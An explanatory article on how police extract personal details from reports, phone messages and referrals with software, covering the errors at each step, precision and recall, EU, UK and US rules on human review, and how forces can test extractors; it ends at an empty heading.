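# Human review of personal data extracted automatically from police records

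## What the software extracts and what the reviewer checks

Police forces keep much of what they know about people in running text, such as officers' reports, witness statements, messages copied from seized phones and referrals from other agencies. Nobody can search that text reliably for a person or a phone number until the details are in database fields. Information extraction is the use of software to put them there. An extractor is a program that finds personal details in a record and outputs them as structured entries, such as a phone number with its owner and that person's role in the case. It may be a set of hand-written rules, a trained model or a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots. Police bodies that use extractors commonly state that a person checks the output. How useful that check is depends a good deal on what the reviewer can see while making it.

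Forms capture only part of what officers write. According to CREST (2026), a British centre for security research, time pressure and differences between forces in systems, training and policy leave fields blank, though the officer's short narrative may hold the answer. In *Ontology for Policing*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran 450 property-crime reports from Rochester, New York, through software that replaces personal and other identifying details with placeholders. The software made 11,424 replacements, about 25 per report. On average, sixteen of those were names of people and nearly five were dates. There was about one number plate for every eight reports and one phone number for every seventeen. These figures count every mention the software found, including any errors, and one person can account for several mentions. The median report had four distinct participants.

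### The main police uses

*Innovations in Natural Language Processing*, an article in a British police science magazine, describes software that identifies people, organisations, vehicles and locations in crime reports so that analysts can group related crimes. Statewatch's *Building the infrastructure* reports that in 2021 EU member states told eu-LISA, the agency that runs large EU databases for borders and justice, that they were already developing and deploying such tools, along with automated translation.

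Seized phones contain far more text. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (Pozzi, Barbera and colleagues, 2025) describes work with Italian prosecutors on two investigations that yielded more than a thousand chats. The investigators told the researchers that fully analyzing even one phone was nearly impossible in most cases, and that transcribing an hour of speech could take up to eight hours. A British force used software to translate over 100,000 messages from about two dozen phones in a day and to map the links between suspects, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Used AI to Dig Through 1.4TB of Evidence*. Probably no one reads every message at that volume.

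A third use is handling child-abuse referrals. Online companies report suspected material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, and the reports then go to police abroad. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, examined one such route in an opinion signed in April 2023. Under the plan, software at the EU police agency Europol would extract data on suspects and victims, along with email addresses and phone numbers, from the referrals and import it all automatically.

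There is less evidence on intelligence logs, the short notes in which police record what informants, officers or the public have passed on. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 policing tasks in England and Wales that LLMs could take over. The tasks closest to extracting data from these logs are summarising reports and redacting them, as redaction also requires the software to find the names. The paper points out that a missed or misread item at this stage can stop a case that should proceed or push forward one that should not. In its real-life example, which involves no personal data, West Midlands Police relied on inaccurate intelligence, part of it from Microsoft Copilot, when deciding to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match in 2025.

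### One report, step by step

Take an invented burglary report, which an officer has typed, printed and scanned:

> V Helen Marsh, 12 Alder Rd, states house entered on 3/4 at 2240. W Tomasz Lis, neighbour, saw S leave in silver Corsa. S known to W as Danny. W rang V from 07700 900142.

V, W and S are police shorthand for victim, witness and suspect. The report comes with a recording in which Mr Lis gives his account in Polish.

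The first step turns images and sound into text. The Rochester software sometimes read a capital I as a vertical bar, which a simple rule corrected, since no name contains a vertical bar. A misread digit is worse because a format check can't catch it. If 07700 900142 becomes 07700 900742, the number is still well formed but may belong to somebody else. Speech is even harder to convert accurately. Pozzi and colleagues compared speech recognition systems on 500 Italian recordings with added noise, and the best system had a word error rate of 0.282, or about 28 wrong, missing or added words for every hundred spoken. Calder and colleagues warn that local dialect can cause a transcription tool to drop or garble references to individuals and their roles. Using an LLM to tidy the transcript can add new errors.

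Translation comes next. Lis is also the Polish word for fox, so a translation program may change the witness's name to Tomasz Fox. It may also soften offensive language, as Calder and colleagues note, and so change what a speaker said about someone. Statewatch's *Annex III*, which summarises official studies of these tools, describes machine translation as useful for choosing which passages to send to a professional translator, but not as evidence. A reviewer who compares the entry "Tomasz Fox" with the English translation will find that they match, and can discover the mistake only by checking the recording or asking a Polish speaker.

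The program then finds the details through named entity recognition, which labels stretches of text by type, such as person, place, date or phone number. The Rochester team combined a trained model with character patterns and the report's own case data. Patterns work well on text with a regular format, such as phone numbers, though a pattern for eleven digits will miss a number that the officer wrote out in words and may match a crime reference number by mistake. A model may label Alder as a surname or miss "Danny". LLMs can also output something that is nowhere in the source. In a trial by Hertfordshire Constabulary that Calder and colleagues cite, an LLM drafted a witness statement containing the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", though nobody had described the woman in the interview.

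Normalising means rewriting each detail in one standard form, so that a search for a number finds it however the officer spaced it. The date 3/4 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. *Information Extraction*, a user guide from 1997, includes a drug-trafficking example in which the software records one date as "?/?/1989" because the text gives only the year. This is sensible, because an extractor that must fill every field will have to guess the day and month. The same example normalises another date to 12/07/1996, which could still mean 12 July or 7 December. Source formats also vary. Pozzi and colleagues received structured text from one investigation and Excel files from the other, and a rule written for one layout may fail on another.

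Linking determines which known person a mention refers to. Suppose the force's database already holds a Daniel Marsh of 12 Alder Road, the victim's son, who once reported a stolen bicycle. "Danny" resembles his name and the address matches, so a program that always returns its best candidate will link the mention to him. To guard against false matches, the system that Pozzi and colleagues built has a second component that uses the best candidate's score and its lead over the runner-up to either accept the link or treat the person as unknown. A third component groups mentions of unknown people, so that "steve" and "steve brown" become one man. Grouping can wrongly merge two people or split one. The Rochester software has a rule that keeps two unknown suspects in the same case separate.

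Next the extractor assigns each person a role. The shorthand helps as long as the officer uses it, but narratives switch to "he" and "the male". The Rochester software extracted 6,686 events and identified who or what had acted in 29.8% of them, and who or what the action affected in 78.8%. Srbinovska and colleagues say this is because reports often state the affected object more explicitly than the actor. People also struggle with roles. When six reviewers answered questions about five of the reports, they reached no clear majority on participants' roles in three of them. Five reports are very few, and the team had removed the names, which may have added to the confusion, but some reports may have no agreed answer against which to mark an entry wrong. In the invented report, the phone number belongs to Mr Lis, but an extractor that attaches it to the person named just before it would assign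 it to Danny.

The last step is loading the entry into the database, where other software can search it and compare it with older records. Caveats tend to be lost at this step, so "known to W as Danny" becomes "Danny". An entry may also be filed in the wrong case or lose its link to the passage it came from. For the referrals, EDPS warned that automatic loading removed a manual step at which staff might have noticed an inaccurate report. In its *Implementation of actions specified in the EDPS Prior consultation opinion on NCMEC* (2025), Europol undertook to mark such entries as "unconfirmed". Without such a label, an officer who finds the entry a year later cannot tell whether the identity was established or guessed.

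### Why a wrong role can do more harm than a misspelling

An entry for the neighbour could contain a misspelt name or a wrong role. If it reads "Tomasz Liz, witness", a search for Lis may fail to find it, and the force may lose touch with a witness or overlook a connection to another case. If it reads "Tomasz Lis, suspect", the name and number are right, so every later search for Mr Lis will wrongly return him as a burglary suspect. The wrong role is also easier to overlook, because a reviewer who only compares spelling and digits with the report will find no error.

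A misspelt name may be another person's real name, and a misread phone number can lead officers to a stranger's door. But the most serious examples involve errors about a person's role. The EDPS agreed with Europol that wrongly marking someone in a police database as a distributor or owner of child sexual abuse material could do "potentially irreparable damage to private and professional relationships". The email address in such an entry may be accurate and still lead to someone who did nothing, if a blackmailer used a stolen account. It can take little to assign such a role. The sample text in the 1997 guide opens with police announcing an arrest, and the output has a slot named "perpetrators", which holds a person and that person's employer.

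### Precision and recall

The software makes two kinds of error. A spurious entry records a detail that is not in the source, or one that the software misread or gave the wrong type, person or role. A missed item is a personal detail that is in the source but not in the output. Spurious entries lower precision, which is the share of entries that are correct. Missed items lower recall, which is the share of the details in the source that appear correctly in the output.

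Suppose 10,000 reports hold 50,000 personal details, five per report. An extractor outputs 50,000 entries, of which 46,000 are correct and 4,000 are spurious, so it has missed 4,000 of the details.

- Precision = correct entries ÷ all entries = 46,000 ÷ 50,000 = 92%
- Recall = correct entries ÷ all details in the source = 46,000 ÷ 50,000 = 92%

Precision and recall are the same here only because the number of entries equals the number of details. A more cautious extractor might output 42,000 entries and get 41,000 right. Its precision would be almost 98% and its recall 82%. A force that quoted only the precision would leave out that this extractor misses more than twice as many details as the first.

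In practice the two groups overlap. If the software gets one character of a number plate wrong, the entry is spurious and the true plate is missed, and a reviewer who corrects the plate fixes both errors. To keep the sums simple, assume that the 4,000 missed details appear nowhere in the output and that the 4,000 spurious entries are surplus, such as a reference number that the software took for a phone number or a second entry that lists a witness as a suspect. Precision also gives every error the same weight. A misspelt street counts for as much as a victim recorded as a suspect, which is a reason to ask for separate figures on roles.

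### Is this entry right, and is anything absent?

A reviewer can answer the first of these questions by comparing an entry with the passage it came from. To answer the second, the reviewer has to read the source, because missed details have no entries to check. In the example, a reviewer could look at all 50,000 entries without seeing any of the 4,000 missed details.

*Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2023) describes software that searched British judges' sentencing remarks for facts about victims and defendants, such as a victim's sex or a defendant's earlier convictions. It showed a reviewer short passages with a suggested answer for each. The reviewer wrongly approved only 5 of 260 answers, but mean recall was 0.56 when each search method could suggest one candidate and 0.78 when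 it could suggest three. The team attributed the missed facts to the search, since the reviewer could not approve a fact that the software had never retrieved. The reviewer was one of the researchers, so a busy officer might well approve more wrong answers. The test also used court text, and police reports are usually shorter and rougher.

The reviewer sometimes needs to read more than the passage on the screen to answer even the first question. The five mistakes came from contradictory passages. In one, the judge had declined to find a lack of premeditation as a mitigating factor, but the reviewer, working from the excerpt, recorded the killing as "not premeditated". Reviewers can also get a person's role wrong this way, because the sentence that names a man may not be the one that identifies him as a witness.

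A statement taken in an interview may itself be incomplete, and Calder and colleagues observe that noticing an omission depends partly on the memory of the people who were in the room. They also argue that an incomplete result from the software is better than none if nobody could have searched the material by hand in reasonable time. This holds for a thousand chats on a seized phone, but the argument is weaker for a one-page crime report that an officer would otherwise have read in full.

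Answering the second question requires a reviewer to do some of the reading that the force bought the extractor to avoid. With one candidate per search method, Butcher and colleagues' reviewer took an average of 102 seconds per document regardless of its length, while the time for manual extraction rose roughly in line with the word count.

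## What the law requires of the human check

Data protection law makes a police force responsible for an entry from the moment the software creates it, but the force can choose how to check it. None of the main EU, British or American rules specifies how much of a report a person must read, or how many wrong entries a reviewer may let through. The rules that require human involvement mostly apply later, when someone decides to arrest or search the person named in the entry, or to refuse them something.

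### Accuracy and roles

*Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive, is the main EU text governing how police, prosecutors and similar bodies process personal data for criminal law purposes. Member states implement it through national law. Its definition of processing includes recording, structuring and combining data. An extractor does all of these, so its entries fall under the same rules as entries that an officer typed.

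Article 4 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The force must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data and be able to demonstrate that it complies. A force that keeps no record of what its reviewers accepted and rejected will find this hard to do. How accurate the data must be depends on their purpose, so a street name that an analyst uses to count burglaries probably needs less checking than an address that officers will visit.

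A record of a statement is accurate if it matches what the person said. Under Recital 30, in the directive's preamble, the accuracy requirement covers the fact that someone made a statement, not whether the statement was true. In the invented burglary report, "known to Mr Lis as Danny" is accurate even if Mr Lis mistook the man for somebody else. "Daniel Marsh, suspect" is inaccurate because neither Mr Lis nor the officer gave that name.

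Article 6 requires forces to distinguish clearly, "where applicable and as far as possible", between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, such as witnesses. It counts someone as a suspect only if there are "serious grounds" to think that the person has broken the criminal law or will soon do so. An extractor assigns roles from the wording of a report, but the position of a name in a sentence is not a serious ground for suspecting someone. Because "as far as possible" leaves room for reports in which the role is unclear, an extractor that can output "role unknown" fits Article 6 better than one that must always assign a role.

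Article 7 comes closest to requiring a review. Before a force sends data to another body or makes them available, it must verify their quality "as far as practicable". It must also, as far as possible, add information that lets a receiving authority judge how accurate, complete and reliable the data are. Article 7 does not specify that a person must verify the data, so a force could argue that automatic checks are enough. But it covers incomplete data as well as inaccurate data, so checking only the extracted entries, without looking for missing ones, meets only part of the duty.

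Police should not hold some entries even if they are accurate. Article 10 allows police to process data on health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and similar matters only where strictly necessary. If a witness mentions that a neighbour has HIV, for example, an extractor may record this accurately. The reviewer can confirm the entry against the report, but also has to ask whether the force needs the information.

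### Decisions about the person

Article 11 of the directive prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. National or EU law may authorise exceptions, but must then give the person at least the right to human intervention.

Creating an entry will rarely count as a decision under Article 11. Suppose the extractor wrongly records Mr Lis as a suspect, and an officer arrests him a year later on the strength of that entry. The officer made the decision to arrest, so it probably did not rest "solely" on automated processing, even if the officer never opened the burglary report. Article 11 therefore does little for Mr Lis, although Article 4 still applies to the incorrect entry.

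The directive does not cover EU agencies. Europol works under *Regulation (EU) 2016/794*, whose Article 30 concerns sensitive data and data on victims, witnesses and children. Europol may process such data, including by extracting it, only where this is strictly necessary and proportionate. As adopted in 2016, Article 30 also barred national authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on automated processing of sensitive data, unless national or EU law expressly authorised it. Since a 2022 reform, the general data protection rules for EU bodies, which contain their own ban on solely automated decisions, have also applied to Europol's operational data.

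Preparing a decision can legally count as taking one. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit agency had calculated a score for how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender then refused her one. The agency argued that only the lender had taken a decision. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to explain it.

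The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, but Article 11 has similar wording. How far the reasoning applies to an extractor depends on how the extracted entry is used. The argument is weaker for a phone number, which is not a prediction about its owner and which an investigator will usually weigh with other information. It is stronger if officers routinely stop everyone whom a database lists as a suspect, because the role assigned by the software then largely determines what happens to the person, even though an officer carries out the stop.

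### Reviewing matches in passenger data

The Court has described what human review should involve for one kind of police data, airline booking records. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send these records to a special unit in each member state, whose software compares them with police databases and set criteria. Staff must review every match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on.

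In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the Court required each unit to give its reviewers clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the software discriminated. The unit must document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. Where appropriate, authorities must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention, which can leave reviewers with little to check if nobody can work out why the software flagged a passenger.

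According to European Commission figures the Court cited, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the match was wrong for at least five of every six people the software had identified. The review evidently prevented many mistakes, but the figures do not show how many wrong matches reviewers confirmed.

Reviewing passenger-data matches also differs from checking an extractor's output. A reviewer who rejects most matches expects the next one to be wrong, whereas 92% of the extracted entries in the earlier example were correct. The judgment interprets a directive on passenger data, so it does not apply directly to ordinary police records. A police force could still adopt its main requirements: written criteria, a record of each review, and a reviewer whose decision is acted on.

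### Whether the AI Act covers an extractor

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it, or to overlook what it leaves out. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the police force, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

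Reviewers can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness. A provider could put a warning on the screen and claim to comply with Article 14 while reviewers keep approving wrong entries at the same rate.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it (European Union, 2024). But EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement as disproportionate. There is no two-person rule for names or phone numbers taken from text.

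Point 6 of Annex III lists the high-risk uses in law enforcement, including software that evaluates the reliability of evidence and software that profiles people during an investigation. The list applies to Europol as well as to national police. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not count "data extraction and linking" as evaluating evidence, and they treat translation, transcription and the structuring of data the same way. The draft went out for consultation in May 2026 and may change. If the final version keeps this passage, an ordinary extractor will probably not be high-risk, so Article 14 would not require anyone to check its output.

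An extractor that falls within a listed use may still be exempt. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make. Recital 53 of the Act gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which is close to a definition of extraction. The provider decides whether the exemption applies. According to the Commission, it must read the exemption narrowly, and a system that ranks material or labels it "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task.

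A high-risk system remains high-risk when a human reviewer is added. The Commission reasons that classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, which a human check does not change. At most, the way people use the system can help show that its task is narrow or preparatory.

The exemption is never available for a listed system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. The Commission specifies that evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so copying someone's age or phone number is not enough. It is less clear whether extracting a person's role counts as profiling. If an officer has typed "W Tomasz Lis", the extractor only converts the letter to "witness". But a model that reads an unclear account and works out who probably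 committed the burglary is making a judgement about a person. The draft guidelines treat software that uses witness descriptions and other personal data to single out potential suspects as profiling. An extractor that turned "Danny" into Daniel Marsh and marked him as a suspect would come close to that.

Whether an extractor is high-risk also depends on the systems it is connected to. Under the draft guidelines, linked systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. An extractor that supplies names to a program for ranking suspects could therefore be high-risk even if it would not be on its own. The Commission allows an exception for preparatory components that are genuinely separable, but only if they do not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. This condition is difficult for an extractor to meet, because police forces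 buy extractors to supply other systems with data. However, the draft excludes some quite consequential tools from the profiling category, such as a program that reads crime reports, including descriptions of suspects, and suggests which offences the same person committed.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database, though law enforcement entries go into a section closed to the public. A provider whose extractor falls outside point 6 altogether has neither duty, but it must still support AI literacy among its staff, as must the police force that uses the extractor.

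The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A high-risk police system that enters service in November 2027 could therefore run for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies to it.

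### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

British police work under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which keeps the EU directive's main rules on accuracy and categories of person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Part 3's rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

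The Act requires a person to take a "meaningful" part in the decision. A sergeant who clicks "approve" on every recommendation without reading it does not meet this requirement. But the Act does not state how long the sergeant must spend on a case, what material to read or how often to disagree, so two forces with very different reviews could each claim to comply.

The test applies to human involvement in decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect, and accepting an entry into a database will not usually have one. If an officer thinks carefully about whether to arrest Mr Lis but trusts the entry that lists him as a suspect, the arrest probably passes, even if a reviewer approved the entry at a glance.

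The 2025 Act also relaxed the rules for decisions that fail the test. It generally permits significant decisions by software alone, which the earlier law prohibited unless another law authorised them. It requires safeguards, such as telling the person and allowing them to contest the decision, and keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

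### Signed reports in Utah and California

Two American states have passed laws on police reports written with the help of generative AI. Utah's S.B. 180 (2025) requires such a report to carry a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read the report and checked its accuracy. California's S.B. 524 (2025) requires the report to disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the program and which recordings the program drew on.

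These laws cover drafting reports rather than extracting data from them, but they matter here because an extractor may later process the drafted report. If an LLM has invented a detail in a witness statement, as in the Hertfordshire trial, the extractor will copy it correctly, and a reviewer comparing the entry with the statement will find no error. The officer who signs the statement has the best chance of catching the mistake, because that officer was at the interview.

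A signature makes someone responsible, which may encourage care, but it does not show how carefully that person read the draft. California's rule on drafts is more useful for checking this, because an auditor can compare the first draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. If an officer has signed two hundred drafts without changing a word, either the software is very accurate or the officer is not reading the drafts closely. The auditor would need to check the recordings to find out which.

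### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. Because the policies assume that people can do this, in his view, an agency may adopt a flawed tool and give the public a false sense of security by pointing to the person in charge of it. That person is also easy to blame when something goes wrong.

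Much of Green's evidence for the claim about ability comes from tools that predict what someone will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge who doubts a prediction has nothing to compare it with at the time, whereas a reviewer who doubts an extracted phone number can look at the report. Butcher and colleagues' reviewer made few mistakes this way, though busy police staff might make more. Green's claim is stronger for missed items, because a list of entries does not show them.

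Whether a rule requiring human review legitimises a flawed tool depends on the legal effect of involving a person. Under Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive and the British test, involving a person takes the decision out of the rules on automated decisions. This gives a police force a reason to add a reviewer whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. The AI Act is less open to the objection that it legitimises flawed tools, because the Commission will not let a provider escape the high-risk class by adding a human check. But if most extractors are outside that class, this protection will seldom matter for them. The duty of accuracy applies with or without a reviewer, although a force may be tempted to offer the review as proof that it took every reasonable step.

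Defenders of human review can reply that Green has shown problems only with untested oversight. If a force had to show how many errors its reviewers catch, a review that existed only on paper would fail. Green accepts much of this. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can perform the planned oversight, and that the public should be able to examine and approve the justification before the tool is used. The main disagreement is over tools that lack this evidence. Green would keep them out of use, but the laws described here generally let a force use them.

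A duty to measure would show how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose that, in the earlier example, reviewers in one force reject 90% of the 4,000 spurious entries, reviewers in another reject 40%, and neither group rejects a correct entry. The first force's database keeps 400 spurious entries and the second's keeps 2,400. Both forces can truthfully say that a person checked every entry, and neither the wording of Article 4 nor the British test specifies which result is acceptable.

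Writing such a duty into law would be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies as an open problem the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A checklist takes little effort, but a force can complete it even if its reviewers catch no errors. Testing reviewers on real work is more informative but takes more effort. A single required rate for catching errors could also mislead, because reviewers might meet it by catching misspelt streets while overlooking witnesses recorded as suspects. It would not cover missed items either.

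These are reasons to design the test carefully, but they don't justify relying on a review that nobody has tested. The reply to Green is a sound proposal for what the law should require, but it doesn't defend the current rules, because none of them requires a police force to show how many errors its reviewers catch. The closest is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum, and the stated figure measures the accuracy of the software, not the reviewer.

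| Rule | Applies to | What it demands | Sets an error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law Enforcement Directive, Articles 4 and 7 | Every entry, with extra duties before sharing | Accurate data, reasonable steps to correct errors, and a quality check before sharing as far as practicable | No |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 6 | Every entry about a person | A clear distinction between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, as far as possible | No |
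| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Later decisions | No solely automated decision with serious adverse effects, unless a law authorises it with safeguards | No |
| Europol Regulation, Article 30 (2016 text) | Sensitive data and later decisions based on them | Strict necessity for processing, and no solely automated adverse decision unless a law expressly authorises it | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, from 2 December 2027 | A design that people can oversee effectively while remaining aware of automation bias | No |
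| *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) | Matches in airline passenger data | Individual human review with objective criteria and records | No |
| *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) | Scores on which a decision-maker draws strongly | Treating the score itself as an automated decision | No |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Later decisions with significant adverse effects | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards if there is none | No |
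| Utah S.B. 180 | Police reports written with generative AI | A disclaimer and the author's certification of accuracy | No |
| California S.B. 524 | Police reports written with AI | Disclosure, a signed verification, the first draft and a record of its sources | No |

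## Testing the software on police records first

None of these laws sets an error rate, so a police force has to find out for itself what its extractor gets wrong, and it should do this before deciding how people will check the output. If the extractor outputs many false addresses but misses few real ones, a reviewer can go down the list and delete the false ones. If it misses half the account numbers, somebody has to read the reports to find them.

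A single score will not show which problem the force has. Developers often quote F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the earlier example, the first extractor has 92% precision and 92% recall, so its F1 is 0.92. The more cautious one has an F1 of 0.89, which looks almost as good even though it misses more than twice as many details.

A good score on other kinds of text may not carry over to police records. Schraagen, Brinkhuis and Bex (2017), in *Evaluation of Named Entity Recognition in Dutch online criminal complaints*, tested Frog, a free program for analysing Dutch, on fraud complaints that members of the public had typed into the Dutch police website. Frog's entity recogniser had an F1 of 0.80 on text similar to its training material, which included newspapers, brochures and Wikipedia pages, but 0.38 on the complaints.

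### Building a reference set

A reference set is a collection of records that people have annotated with agreed answers, so that the force can score the software against those answers. The records should come from the force's own files.

A simple random sample will contain too few of the rarer details. The Rochester software found only 26 phone numbers in 450 reports, so 250 similar reports would hold about 14. An extractor that gets 19% of phone numbers wrong would still get all 14 right about one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if a test of *n* details finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. A force that wants to be fairly sure the rate is under 1% would need to check about 300 phone numbers and find no errors.

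The force should sample each source separately (typed reports, scanned statements, phone messages, referrals) and add records that contain the rarer details. It should find those extra records with a crude search for any long string of digits rather than with the extractor, which would pick only records in which it had already succeeded. The search will still miss numbers written out as words.

The force then needs to weight the results by the share of details that comes from each type of record. Suppose recall is 95% on crime reports and 70% on phone messages, and the force tests equal numbers of details from each. The plain average is 82.5%. If nine in ten of the force's details come from crime reports and the rest from phone messages, the overall recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. The force should keep the separate figures too, since the relevant figure for a reviewer who handles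 phone messages is 70%.

Two people should annotate every record independently, without seeing the extractor's output, which might influence them. They need written instructions on awkward cases, such as whether a nickname counts as a name. The Dutch annotators had to decide how to treat web platforms, because Marktplaats is a company in "I received a message from Marktplaats", but Facebook is more like a place in "I met him on Facebook".

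After measuring how closely the two agree, the force settles the differences. The Dutch annotators discussed theirs. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Adapted Pipeline for Structured Information Extraction from Police Incident Announcements*, had a professor decide the disputed items in 4,933 Chinese police announcements. Most of the disputes concerned free-text descriptions of the offence and the police response. Some records may have no right answer, as with the participants' roles in Rochester, and the force should label these as unclear instead of picking an answer.

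Testing the software does not take very long. In the Dutch study, an expert annotated 100 complaints, about 8,500 words, in an hour. A non-expert who only judged the 227 entries that Frog had produced from the same complaints took 20 minutes. The quicker method gave similar results for precision. Four people who judged a larger set of Frog's entries found 36% fully correct, compared with 35% in the full test. But the quicker method cannot measure recall, as Schraagen and colleagues note.

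### How far the annotators agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa works well when both people label the same items from a fixed list, for example when they mark each of 500 names as victim, witness or suspect.

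Kappa is a poor measure of whether two people find the same details, because it depends on how many unmarked words are counted. Suppose two people read 10,000 words, each marks 500 one-word details, and 400 of the marks coincide. They agree on 9,800 words, most of which neither marked. Observed agreement is 0.98, chance agreement is 0.905, and kappa is 0.79. If the calculation covers only the 600 words that at least one person marked, kappa falls to −0.20, which is worse than chance, for the same marks. When details span several words, as addresses do, it is unclear how to count the stretches of text that neither person marked.

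Pairwise F1 avoids this problem. It treats one person's annotations as the answers and scores the other's against them:

Pairwise F1 = 2 × matching annotations ÷ (first person's total + second person's total)

Here F1 is 2 × 400 ÷ (500 + 500) = 0.80. It stays the same whichever person's annotations serve as the answers and however many unmarked words there are. The force can compare this figure directly with the software's F1. The Dutch annotators reported a kappa of 0.75 for exact agreement on wording and type, which cannot be compared directly with Frog's F1.

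*Named Entity Recognition to Detect Criminal Texts on the Web* (Skórzewski, Pieniowski and Demenko, 2022) describes a tool built for the Polish Border Guard that searches online text for signs of smuggling and other crimes. Two linguistics students marked 50 texts using detailed guidelines and agreed with each other at a pairwise F1 of only 0.62. The best version of the software scored 0.52. The students mostly agreed on quantities and prices (0.85) but hardly at all on places (0.12), partly because they could not tell whether to mark the whole of "up to 50 km from Sandomierz" or just the town.

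For identifiers, which included names, phone numbers and email addresses, the published figures imply that one student marked 32, the other marked 18, and only 7 matched. That gives an F1 of 14 ÷ 50, or 0.28. One version of the software scored 0.62 on the same category, so it agreed with the first student much better than the second student did. The two students probably had different ideas of what an identifier was, and the software's rules happened to be closer to the first student's. Its higher score is therefore weak evidence that it was better than a person at finding identifiers.

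Disagreement between people limits how precisely a police force can score the software. If two trained annotators have an agreement score of 0.80 on roles, a supplier's claim that its new version has improved from 0.80 to 0.82 means very little. Resolving the annotators' disagreements makes the reference set more consistent, but some of the agreed answers will still be judgement calls.

### Exact and partial matches

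The force also has to decide what counts as a correct entry. In the burglary report, the victim's address is "12 Alder Rd". If the extractor outputs "Alder Rd", exact matching counts this as an error, which lowers both precision and recall. Partial matching gives credit for finding most of the address.

The scoring rule can change the result a great deal. Frog's F1 on the Dutch complaints was 0.71 if any overlap with a real detail counted, 0.58 if the boundaries had to be right, and 0.38 if the type had to be right as well. If a force compares one supplier's 0.71 with another's 0.38, the difference may come from the scoring rules.

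Partial credit makes sense for some details, such as addresses, because an officer can still use "Alder Rd" and a reviewer can add the house number in seconds. But phone numbers, number plates, bank accounts, email addresses and dates of birth should count as wrong unless the full string is correct. If the extractor outputs 07700 900742 instead of 07700 900142, a similarity score would give it 91% for ten correct digits out of eleven, but officers cannot use it to reach Mr Lis. The force should put the extracted and correct versions into the same format before comparing them, so that +44 7700 900142 counts as correct.

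The extractor may copy Mr Lis's number exactly but assign it to Danny, so the test should score the whole entry, including the owner and role. It should also report separately how many entries failed only on the role.

### Results on police and crime text

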